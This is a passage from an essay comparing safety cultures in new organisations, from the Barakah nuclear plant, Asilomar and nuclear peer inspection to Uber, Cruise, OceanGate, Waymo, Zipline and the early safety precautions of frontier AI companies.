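- It needed tighter control over the builder's design changes, so that all of them reached the operating procedures and the training.

The last of these could have left operators with training for a plant that differed from the one in front of them.

The following summer, the IAEA's *Report of the INIR Phase 3 Mission to the UAE* (2018) found that Nawah still had to finish its operating procedures and the training and certification of key staff. Nawah had planned to load fuel in 2018 but postponed this to late 2019 or early 2020, partly to finish training its operators (World Nuclear News, *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training*). A reactor of that size can produce about 11 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so the delay was expensive. But Nawah did not yet have a licence, so the delay is weaker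 evidence of a safety culture than if the company had been free to start.

The last inspection before start-up came from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), through which plant operators review each other. *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), by the New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group, explains that reviewers use much the same methods as the IAEA's safety culture audits and also observe control-room crews on a simulator. They look for signs that a construction project is becoming an organisation that puts nuclear safety first. The plant should correct any serious safety problem before starting a chain reaction in the reactor. WANO's reviewers came to Barakah in November 2019 and concluded that the first reactor was ready, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah unit ready for operation, WANO finds*.

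The regulator issued the licence in February 2020. It had read a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. Engineers also applied lessons from Fukushima by strengthening the plant's cooling and electrical systems, although the risk of earthquakes at the site was low, according to The National's *UAE's nuclear regulator issues operating licence for Barakah plant*.

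The IAEA usually follows up on its findings within two years. At Barakah the follow-up took five years, and by then two reactors were running. World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds operational safety enhanced at UAE plant* reports that the IAEA team found every issue resolved.

On 17 May 2026, a drone struck a generator outside the plant's inner perimeter and started a fire. The third reactor lost outside power, and emergency generators took over. An IAEA mission later judged the response effective, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the attack had shown the value of drills, and Emirati officials partly credited an international emergency exercise in 2021, as Gulf News' *IAEA chief* (2026) reported. Grossi was partly praising his own agency's work, since it had trained the team on duty, according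 to Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety": IAEA*.

By late 2026 Barakah's four reactors had run for about 18 reactor-years, which is far too few to show that the plant is safe. A country with less money might not have managed as much. The better evidence is that experienced outsiders found specific weaknesses in the new organisation two and a half years before it was allowed to start, and the organisation fixed them.

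### Asilomar

Newcomers to the nuclear industry can study decades of accidents at others' plants, but the biologists who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 had none to study in their own field.

In the early 1970s, biologists learned how to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in hamsters, into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks, and as far as anyone knows, every scientist complied.

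At Asilomar about 140 scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment might be. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and restricted laboratories, and biological, chiefly the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules that everyone with an NIH grant had to follow.

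Genentech, the first company founded to use the technique, had started two months earlier. The NIH rules did not legally bind private companies, but Genentech and its competitors generally followed them. They had practical reasons to comply, since their academic partners depended on NIH grants, Congress was considering a law, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH rules compulsory for everyone working there. The rules also required special approval to grow more than ten litres of modified bacteria, and companies needed larger volumes to make insulin in commercial quantities.

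Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Asilomar is an imperfect example of safety because the hazard may have been very small. The NIH began to relax its rules within three years and eventually exempted most experiments. Laboratories have since done the work on an enormous scale without any known harm to the public. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to think that the alarm was a mistake. If the experiments were harmless, the accident record would have been just as clean without rules. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists and young companies will restrain themselves because of a danger nobody has seen, but not that their restraint prevented an accident.

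The restraint also required fairly little sacrifice, because the voluntary pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and hardly anyone had a product to sell. Although their new field had had no accidents, the biologists could borrow precautions from laboratories that worked with dangerous germs. Those laboratories had recorded thousands of infections among their own staff over the years and had developed cabinets, air filters and working habits to prevent them.

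### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Its first chief executive, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of *Nautilus*, so some of Rickover's habits passed directly to the civilian industry.

INPO sends teams to every American plant, including engineers and managers from other companies. The teams watch people at work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice. INPO then gives the plant a score from 1 (the best) to 4. The scores are confidential, which makes it easier for staff to be honest with the inspectors. The industry's mutual insurance company uses them when it sets premiums, so a plant with a bad score pays more for insurance.

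Embarrassment probably matters at least as much. The chief executives of all the companies meet once a year, and those with poor scores have to face those with good ones. The executives with good scores care because the public and the regulator might respond to a meltdown at one plant by closing all of them. They also know enough about reactors not to accept excuses for a badly run plant.

This peer pressure has limits, and at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania it worked only after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had been criticising the plant for years without much effect when the NRC shut it down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Early in 1988 INPO's president told the company that owned the plant that its corporate culture had to change, and the company's president resigned within weeks.

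Peer reviewers can also miss serious damage. At Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve stuck in 1977, workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had corroded through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Less than a centimetre of lining was holding in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the damage.

The typical American reactor went from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The NRC also became much stricter in those years, and operators would have gained experience anyway, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

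Operators around the world founded WANO on the same model in 1989, after Chernobyl. It did not make inspections compulsory for members until 2006. TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, was a member when the tsunami hit the plant in 2011.

In 1979 most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so INPO's members could share their problems without losing customers to each other. The AI companies that now plan a standards body compete for the same customers and staff. They may have a common interest in safety, if a disaster at one would bring strict laws for all, but they have much more to lose by being frank than the electricity companies did.

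### What borrowed experience requires

| Mechanism | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced hires | Travers and Reddemann in the UAE | People who have handled a similar hazard, and the authority to act on what they know |
| A licence needed to start | The UAE regulator's 185 inspections | A regulator who knows what to ask and can refuse |
| Inspection by peers | INPO and WANO | Competent peers, confidentiality, and a reason for peers to care |
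| Rehearsal | Simulator crews and emergency drills | A realistic idea of how an accident would unfold |
| Reporting of near misses | Letters to the director of Naval Reactors | Staff who recognise a near miss, and someone who has to respond |

A founder can arrange the hiring, the rehearsals and the reporting herself, but she can't create a regulator, and peer inspection requires her competitors' agreement. She could invite outside reviewers on her own, as the UAE did, but she would also be free to stop inviting them.

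Even where the knowledge exists, new companies may not have access to it. WANO keeps its review results on a website for members, and the New Unit Assistance Industry Working Group points out that newcomers can't read them until they join. Nobody had systematically collected the lessons from earlier start-up reviews, so each new plant had to rediscover some of them.

A company also has to analyze the near misses that people report. Sullivan, quoted by NAVSEA, says that people have to "pick them apart" to find the related problems. The engineers who wrote memos about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse had done this, but nobody at the manufacturer was required to answer them.

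These mechanisms depend above all on someone having already worked out how things go wrong. Experienced people are useful because they have seen the hazard before, and an inspector has to know what a bad plant looks like. The operators at Three Mile Island had trained on a simulator, but its programmers had not included the accident they later faced, so it could not have prepared them however much they practised.

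An AI company can learn a lot from other fields. People have been defending computer networks against thieves for decades, and biologists know how to handle dangerous information about germs. When a danger is new to everyone, the company's position is more like that of the biologists in 1975, who took precautions from the most similar hazard they could find, began with strict rules, and relaxed them as the evidence came in. This approach is much harder for a company that needs its next release to pay for its computers than it was for the biologists, who paused for seven months and had no product to sell.

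## Young technology firms whose products could kill

Self-driving car companies have worked under that kind of commercial pressure while testing cars that could kill someone on any street. OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a small submersible, also worked under commercial pressure with a product that could kill, as has Zipline, to a lesser extent, in delivering medical supplies by drone. Because they are young technology firms, these companies resemble AI companies more than new airlines do.

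Not all of these firms were new. OceanGate was 14 years old when its submersible imploded, and Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi firm, was ten when it had its worst accident. But each had been running the dangerous part of its business for only about two years.

The same five questions apply to all of these firms. Did people at the firm know about the hazard? Who could stop operations? What happened to people who objected? Did anyone outside the firm have to certify the product? And what did the firm do after it hurt somebody?

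### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo controlled by Uber's software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which the ride-hailing company had set up in 2015.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" in turn, and each time the label changed, it discarded the record of where she had been. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted a collision. Because false alarms were common, Uber had designed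 it to wait a second before braking hard, and not to brake hard at all if the crash had become unavoidable by then.

The woman in the driver's seat was supposed to handle whatever the software could not. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB called her inattention the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture".

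Uber knew about most of these weaknesses. Its instructors used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, although the software had no category for them. Cameras filmed the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 managers identified 18 who had broken the rule against using phones. The penalty was supposed to be dismissal, but nine got retraining instead. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a performance reward at the end of 2017.

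Uber's cars originally carried two people each, but in autumn 2017 the company cut this to one, which let it run more cars. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic brakes during autonomous driving because their radar interfered with its own. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the collision with its brakes active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they overstate how well the brakes would have worked. Still, Uber had removed two safeguards and was relying on one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving.

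Google had already found out how badly people supervise self-driving cars. In the early 2010s it let employees commute in cars that drove themselves on motorways, and filmed them. One employee turned round at 65 mph to look for a laptop on the back seat, and another fell asleep. Google gave up the idea of selling a system that needed a human to watch it. It discussed the experiment publicly before the Tempe crash, so Uber could have learned from it.

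Nobody at the Uber unit worked on safety full-time. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, was also the safety manager. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, warned executives and lawyers by email. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes his complaint that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He also thought that several operators had not been properly vetted or trained. Miller left Uber the same month he sent the email, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reported that investigators learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor. Arizona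 did not require companies to apply before they tested cars with a person inside, and its agencies had not asked them for safety information.

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. It resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a chime sounded if a camera detected the driver looking away for several seconds. Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, because engineers had solved the radar problem by changing a frequency. A separate safety department reported on the developers' work, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

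Uber also began building a safety management system, a formal set of duties, hazard reviews, reporting channels and audits. It expected to finish in 2024 but sold its self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, at the end of 2020. In June 2021 the NTSB's chairman told Aurora (2021) that the board had graded the work "Exceeds Recommended Action", a grade it had given to only five other highway recommendations since 2010. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the case's closing to April 2024, which seems to conflict with that interview. If the earlier date is right, the board gave its top grade to a system that was about three years from completion.

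Uber did not need a death to discover the remedies, since it had put two people in each car until the autumn before the death. People who think that only harm changes a company can still cite Uber as a good example, because it made the changes Miller had sought in his email within nine months of the death, though he had sent that email only five days before it.

### What Cruise told the regulators

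Cruise, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016, began offering driverless rides in September 2021. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

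The collision alone is weak evidence that Cruise was careless. The company counted it as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At the rates that Waymo, its main rival, uses as a benchmark, human drivers would have had between one and two crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance. One event is also too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from one injury per 200 million miles to one per 900,000.

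Cruise did itself much more damage the following day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, describes a company preoccupied with its press coverage. News stories had blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident without mentioning the Nissan, and executives worked through the night to correct them.

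After a Cruise car hit a woman and dragged her, an engineer told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. that the car had moved with her beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the day's meetings with officials. Those who briefed the officials planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging rather than describe it aloud. They did not mention the dragging, and in three of the meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the car hit the woman. Cruise had a written playbook for serious incidents, but at least one employee told lawyers that the team had abandoned it because it took too much manual work.

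Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive officials, but it had not interviewed those officials. Its conclusion looks generous to Cruise, which admitted to federal prosecutors in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

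The fines were small for a company of this size. Fortune (2024) reported that the state regulator could have imposed up to $1.5 million. Cruise offered $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500. The other consequences were much worse. Cruise recalled its 950 cars, its co-founders and nine other leaders left, and it laid off 24% of its staff, according to CBT News. It went back to testing with human drivers in 2024 but never reopened its driverless service. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

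Cruise had more safeguards than Uber had in Tempe. It needed state permits, and GM told its investors that Cruise had a safety management system and that safety would be "the gating metric" for growth. Cruise also had warnings. In 2022 someone who claimed to work there wrote anonymously to the utilities regulator that many employees thought the service was not ready but were afraid to admit it. An anonymous letter is weak evidence, and any large company has unhappy employees, but this one fits what the lawyers found later. In August 2023 the state asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Cruise seems to have learned the formal lessons of the Uber crash but not the habit of telling outsiders bad news.

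### OceanGate

Stockton Rush, an aerospace engineer, co-founded OceanGate in Washington state in 2009. He gave his submersible, *Titan*, a hull made largely of carbon fibre, which is lighter than the steel or titanium that other builders used but behaves less predictably under repeated pressure.

In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, inspected the submersible *Titan* and wrote a report on its faults. Nobody had scanned the hull for hidden flaws, and the manufacturer had rated the window for only 1,300 metres, although OceanGate planned to dive to the *Titanic*, at about 3,800 metres. The company dismissed Lochridge within days. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. He withdrew the complaint when they settled.

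That March more than three dozen specialists signed a letter warning Rush that his approach could end in catastrophe. They wanted him to have *Titan* classed, meaning that an independent society would check its design, materials and construction against published rules. OceanGate refused, saying in 2019 that explaining each innovation to outsiders would slow the company down. It was not legally required to have the vessel classed, because *Titan* dived in international waters and OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists".

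*Titan* reached the *Titanic* 13 times in 2021 and 2022. Thirteen safe dives are consistent with a risk of death as high as one in five per dive, at 95% confidence, though Rush may have found them reassuring. The risk was probably also rising. In July 2022 people on board heard a loud bang as *Titan* came up, and afterwards its sensors recorded a different pattern of strain in the hull. The NTSB later concluded that the layers of carbon fibre had probably begun to separate. OceanGate carried on diving, even though it had installed the sensors to warn of this kind of damage.

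On 18 June 2023, *Titan* imploded and killed Rush and his four passengers. Investigators for the US Coast Guard, whose report came out in August 2025, thought the main cause was OceanGate's failure to follow established engineering practice for safety, testing and maintenance, according to The Maritime Executive (2025). They also found large gaps between the company's written safety rules and its practices, and concluded that it had fired people to deter others from raising concerns, as The Independent's *Titan sub disaster report latest* (2025) reported. If Rush had lived, he would probably have faced criminal charges, according to Michigan Public (2025).

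Rush is a problem for the theory that leaders become careful when they share the danger. Like du Pont beside his gunpowder mills, he put himself at risk in front of his staff, by piloting *Titan* himself. His presence proved only that he sincerely believed the hull was sound. It may even have made the dives more dangerous, because customers could reasonably assume that a man would not risk his own life in an unsafe submersible.

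### Waymo's record

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009 and did not charge passengers until late 2018. Before Waymo releases new software or opens in a new city, it draws up a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Under the method Waymo published in 2023, engineers look separately for hazards in the car's equipment, its driving and the daily running of the service. Waymo's own staff decide whether the argument is good enough, so the method depends on their willingness to reject it.

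The results are easier to judge, because American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars to the federal government. Waymo (2023) announced no reported injuries in its first million miles without anyone at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covered 7.14 million miles. Waymo's total had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026, according to its safety page.

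| Miles without a driver | Crashes with any injury | Rate per million miles | Approximate 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3 |
| 7.14 million | about 3 | 0.41 | 0.09 to 1.2 |
| 271.3 million | about 180 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 |

Waymo puts the rate for human drivers in the same areas at 3.77, or 1.95 in Phoenix. Its cars had not injured anyone after a million miles, but at these rates that was too little driving to show that they were safer than people, at least in Phoenix. Waymo could show this after seven million miles.

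Serious injuries are rarer, so they take longer to measure. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than for human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. At Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance, so the result depends on about two Waymo crashes. The true reduction could have been as small as 40%. By June 2026, Waymo had had about three such crashes, against 58 expected for human drivers, so the reduction is now very likely at least 85%.

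Waymo chose the benchmark, so the comparison calls for some caution. It raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. The benchmark leaves out motorways and describes average drivers, including drunk ones. But these choices could hardly explain a fivefold difference in injuries. Deaths are still too rare to compare, since human drivers in the United States would be responsible for only about three in that many miles.

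In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because they could run into gates and chains. That autumn its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off, and said the company declined. The cars broke the law again after an update meant to fix the problem, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 of them. In January 2026 the NTSB began investigating the school bus cases. That month a Waymo car also hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

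After counting about 20 violations around its school buses, the district asked Waymo to pause service for a few hours a day. No child had been hurt, and Waymo declined, perhaps because it weighed a small risk against its overall record. A company with a strong safety culture would probably have agreed to the pause.

### A drone company that needed a certificate

Zipline, a Californian company founded in 2014, began delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016, partly because American rules did not yet allow such flights. Its drones carry no people, so the danger is to people on the ground and to other aircraft. From early on, the company gave each drone a parachute that opens if something essential fails.

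Zipline needed the same kind of certificate as a small charter company to run an airline-style service in the United States, so it had to name qualified people to run flying and maintenance. Uber's unit, whose operations chief doubled as safety manager, would have had trouble meeting that requirement. Zipline got its certificate in June 2022, nearly six years after its first delivery in Rwanda. In September 2023, the FAA let it fly without human observers along the route.

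By early 2026 Zipline claimed more than two million deliveries without a serious injury. If the claim is right, the true rate is probably below 1.5 serious injuries per million deliveries. But a falling drone usually lands where nobody is standing, so a clean record is easier to achieve with drones than with cars.

### The five firms side by side

| Firm | Hazard known? | Who could stop operations? | People who objected | Outside certification | After harm |
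|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's unit | Yes | Executives, none of them a safety specialist | A manager warned executives and left that month | None in Arizona | Stopped for nine months, rebuilt its safety work, sold the unit |
| Cruise | Apparently not the dragging | Executives and the state | An anonymous letter claimed that staff were afraid | State permits | Left out the dragging, lost its permit, closed |
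| OceanGate | Yes | The chief executive | Dismissed one and sued him | Refused it | Founder died, company closed |
| Waymo | Yes, in the case of inattentive drivers | Executives and the state | No public case | State permits | Recalls, but kept driving near Austin's schools |
| Zipline | Yes | Executives and the FAA | No public case | Air carrier certificate | No serious injury reported |

The table makes the differences between these firms look clearer than they are. Uber, Cruise and OceanGate are famous because they hurt people, and Waymo and Zipline are included because they mostly haven't. Almost any difference between cases chosen by their outcomes looks like a cause.

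The two groups have also received very different levels of scrutiny. Lawyers read Cruise's messages from the night of the accident, and federal investigators spent two years on OceanGate. Nobody has published a similar search of Waymo's or Zipline's files, which might also contain ignored warnings. "No public case" in the table could mean that nobody objected, that managers listened, or that the objectors signed agreements to keep quiet.

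### How much could be luck?

Chance alone could explain some of the outcomes. By March 2018 Uber's cars had driven between two and three million miles in autonomous mode. Americans drive close to 100 million miles for each death on the roads, so a fleet as safe as an average driver would have had about a 3% chance of killing someone over that distance. Uber's cars were therefore probably less safe than the average driver. But several companies were testing cars, and if five had each driven three million miles at the average risk, there would have been about a one in six chance of a death at one of them, and investigators would then have examined that firm.

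Luck is a poor explanation for OceanGate's fatal accident. By the industry's own count, classed submersibles had gone about 50 years without a death, while *Titan* killed everyone on board within about 15 deep dives. Luck also can't explain Waymo's injury figures, which are now based on hundreds of millions of miles.

Warning signs from before the accident are better evidence about Uber than the death itself. Miller sent his email, and Uber removed the second operator, before anyone knew the outcome. Lochridge's dismissal also preceded the accident in his case. Hindsight can't have created these facts, though it affects which ones people remember.

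Cruise and Waymo make the fairest comparison because they ran similar cars in the same city under the same permits. By September 2023 they had driven similar distances, and an outsider would have struggled to rank them by the number of pedestrians they had injured. The state permits did not show which company was safer, but they let California stop Cruise within weeks. Arizona's governor also stopped Uber, but only after a death, because nobody in the state had been collecting information that might have given him a reason to act sooner.

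A rich parent company seems to make a young firm more cautious only if the parent is willing to spend its money on waiting. Waymo's advantage is often attributed to the wealth of Alphabet, which could wait almost ten years for the first fare. Cruise also had a rich parent, GM, but GM had announced that Cruise would bring in $1 billion in revenue in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030, and the San Francisco service was supposed to start producing that revenue.

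Haste is the most consistent difference between the firms that did harm and the others. Uber dropped the second operator from its cars so it could run more of them, OceanGate avoided classification because it was slow, and Cruise was trying to expand when it left the dragging out of its briefings. Among the others, Google gave up a product it could have sold years earlier, and Zipline spent years working through the FAA's requirements. This pattern comes from only five firms, and the cautious ones had advantages, because Google had other income and the FAA gave Zipline no choice. The Austin school buses are also an exception to it. Still, an outsider could have seen most of these decisions at the time, before knowing the outcome.

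## What AI companies put in place in their first years

The founders of the first frontier AI companies were worried about machines that nobody had built yet. Shane Legg, who started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit, so that the need to earn money wouldn't interfere with benefiting humanity. About five years later, several of its senior staff left to start Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had, and that they weren't confident this would go well.

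If founders can make a company careful by being afraid in advance, these companies should have taken unusual precautions before they sold anything.

| Company | Founded | Stated purpose | First product | Precautions before it | First safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else | Streams, a hospital app (2017) | Safety research, a promised ethics board | May 2024 |
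| OpenAI | December 2015 | Benefit humanity as a whole | Paid access to GPT-3 (June 2020) | Staged release of GPT-2, vetting of customers | December 2023 |
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Reliable, steerable AI and research on its risks | Claude (March 2023) | Safety research, a model held back (self-reported) | September 2023 |
| xAI | March 2023 | Understand the universe | Grok (November 2023) | An outside safety adviser | August 2025 |
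| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Build safe superintelligence and nothing else | None known | None published | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | AI that people can understand and customise | Tinker (October 2025) | Vetting of customers, a promise of testing (self-reported) | None known |

The six companies are not fully independent of one another, because five of them share a history. Musk helped to found OpenAI before he founded xAI, and former OpenAI executives started Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. If Schein is right that people bring assumptions from their previous jobs, OpenAI's early habits may have spread to the other four.

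### First products

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board, whose members Google never named. By 2016 DeepMind's researchers were publishing work on how to build AI that people can safely interrupt. Its first product for outsiders was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of kidney injury. The app used a standard health service formula rather than AI. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients so that it could build and test the app.

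In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that a hospital trust had broken the law by sharing patient data with DeepMind. DeepMind admitted that in its hurry to be useful it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data. The trust was legally responsible for the breach, and there is no sign that anyone was injured. Still, DeepMind had negotiated an ethics board for future AI but missed an ordinary data protection problem with an app.

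OpenAI's first product was paid access to its language model GPT-3, and its staff reviewed what customers intended to build before letting them launch. It was less formal about ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 as a free "research preview". Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched, said in 2024 that the board learned of the launch from Twitter. Toner had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman has said he disagrees with her recollection of events.

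In March 2023, Elon Musk incorporated xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. The company released Grok that November, after what it said was two months of training. Its visible safety arrangements were an adviser, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Musk's theory that a very curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. Musk may sincerely believe this, but engineers can't use it to decide what to test before a release.

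Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Its staff avoid the pressure of a launch date, but they can't learn from the near misses that come with running a service. In late 2025, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, promised at its launch to test its systems for misuse and monitor them after release. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers adjust existing models, and the company initially vetted applicants.

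None of the six companies had a safety framework (a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards) before releasing its first product, though hardly anyone had proposed one before 2023. Anthropic published the first framework six months after it began selling Claude, having said in *Core views* that it planned something similar. OpenAI followed three months later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft on time and the final version in August 2025, 21 months after it released Grok.

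DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all published their first safety frameworks within a two-year period. DeepMind was nearly 14 years old by then, OpenAI was eight, and Anthropic and xAI were each less than three. The younger companies took less time mostly because they were founded closer to when the idea became fashionable.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI took its best-known early precaution before it had anything to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a smaller version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

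OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May 2019, another in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers early access. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.72 out of 10 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

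Many AI researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and suspected a publicity stunt. The delay also gave less time than OpenAI had planned. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model and estimated that training it had taken about $50,000 of computing.

Like the biologists at Asilomar, OpenAI restrained itself because of a harm that had not happened, and gave up little money by doing so. The episode is good evidence that a three-year-old organisation can invent a precaution and follow it through, but not that it would do the same with customers waiting. OpenAI later kept GPT-3 on its own computers and charged for access, but this was both safer and more profitable than publishing it, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would give up revenue for safety.

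OpenAI later adopted a general policy of releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear, which it calls iterative deployment. In 2019, it studied a small version of GPT-2 before releasing a bigger one, but with ChatGPT it relied much more on the public to find problems.

### The first Claude

Anthropic's founders may have given up more. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became famous within weeks. In March 2023, Anthropic explained that it had begun to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

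In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper about training an assistant of this kind, so the company evidently had one, but outsiders can't confirm why it kept it back. It had just raised $580 million and didn't need revenue, and it had little experience of running a public service. By the time it released Claude, its biggest investor, the cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried, had gone bankrupt, and ChatGPT had shown that chatbots could attract an enormous market. Anthropic may have waited out of caution while it was under little commercial pressure, or because it wasn't ready, and these facts are consistent with both explanations.

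Critics have doubted the second half of the account too. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum copy of the post, wrote that Claude sounded like an advance on what was then public. OpenAI released GPT-4, generally the stronger model, on the day Claude went on sale, so the objection applies mainly to the earlier trials with business partners. A broader complaint, summarized in the forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, is that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression they would never push the frontier, then pushed it with Claude 3 Opus in 2024. It is hard to check what impression the leaders gave because the conversations were private.

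Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is still some evidence of a safety culture, and stronger evidence than a written policy. But only the company can vouch for its reasons, and it had plenty of money at the time, so the decision is weaker evidence than a costly delay that outsiders could check.

### Grades from outside

The most detailed outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose newest edition came out in July. The institute asked seven academics and campaigners to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

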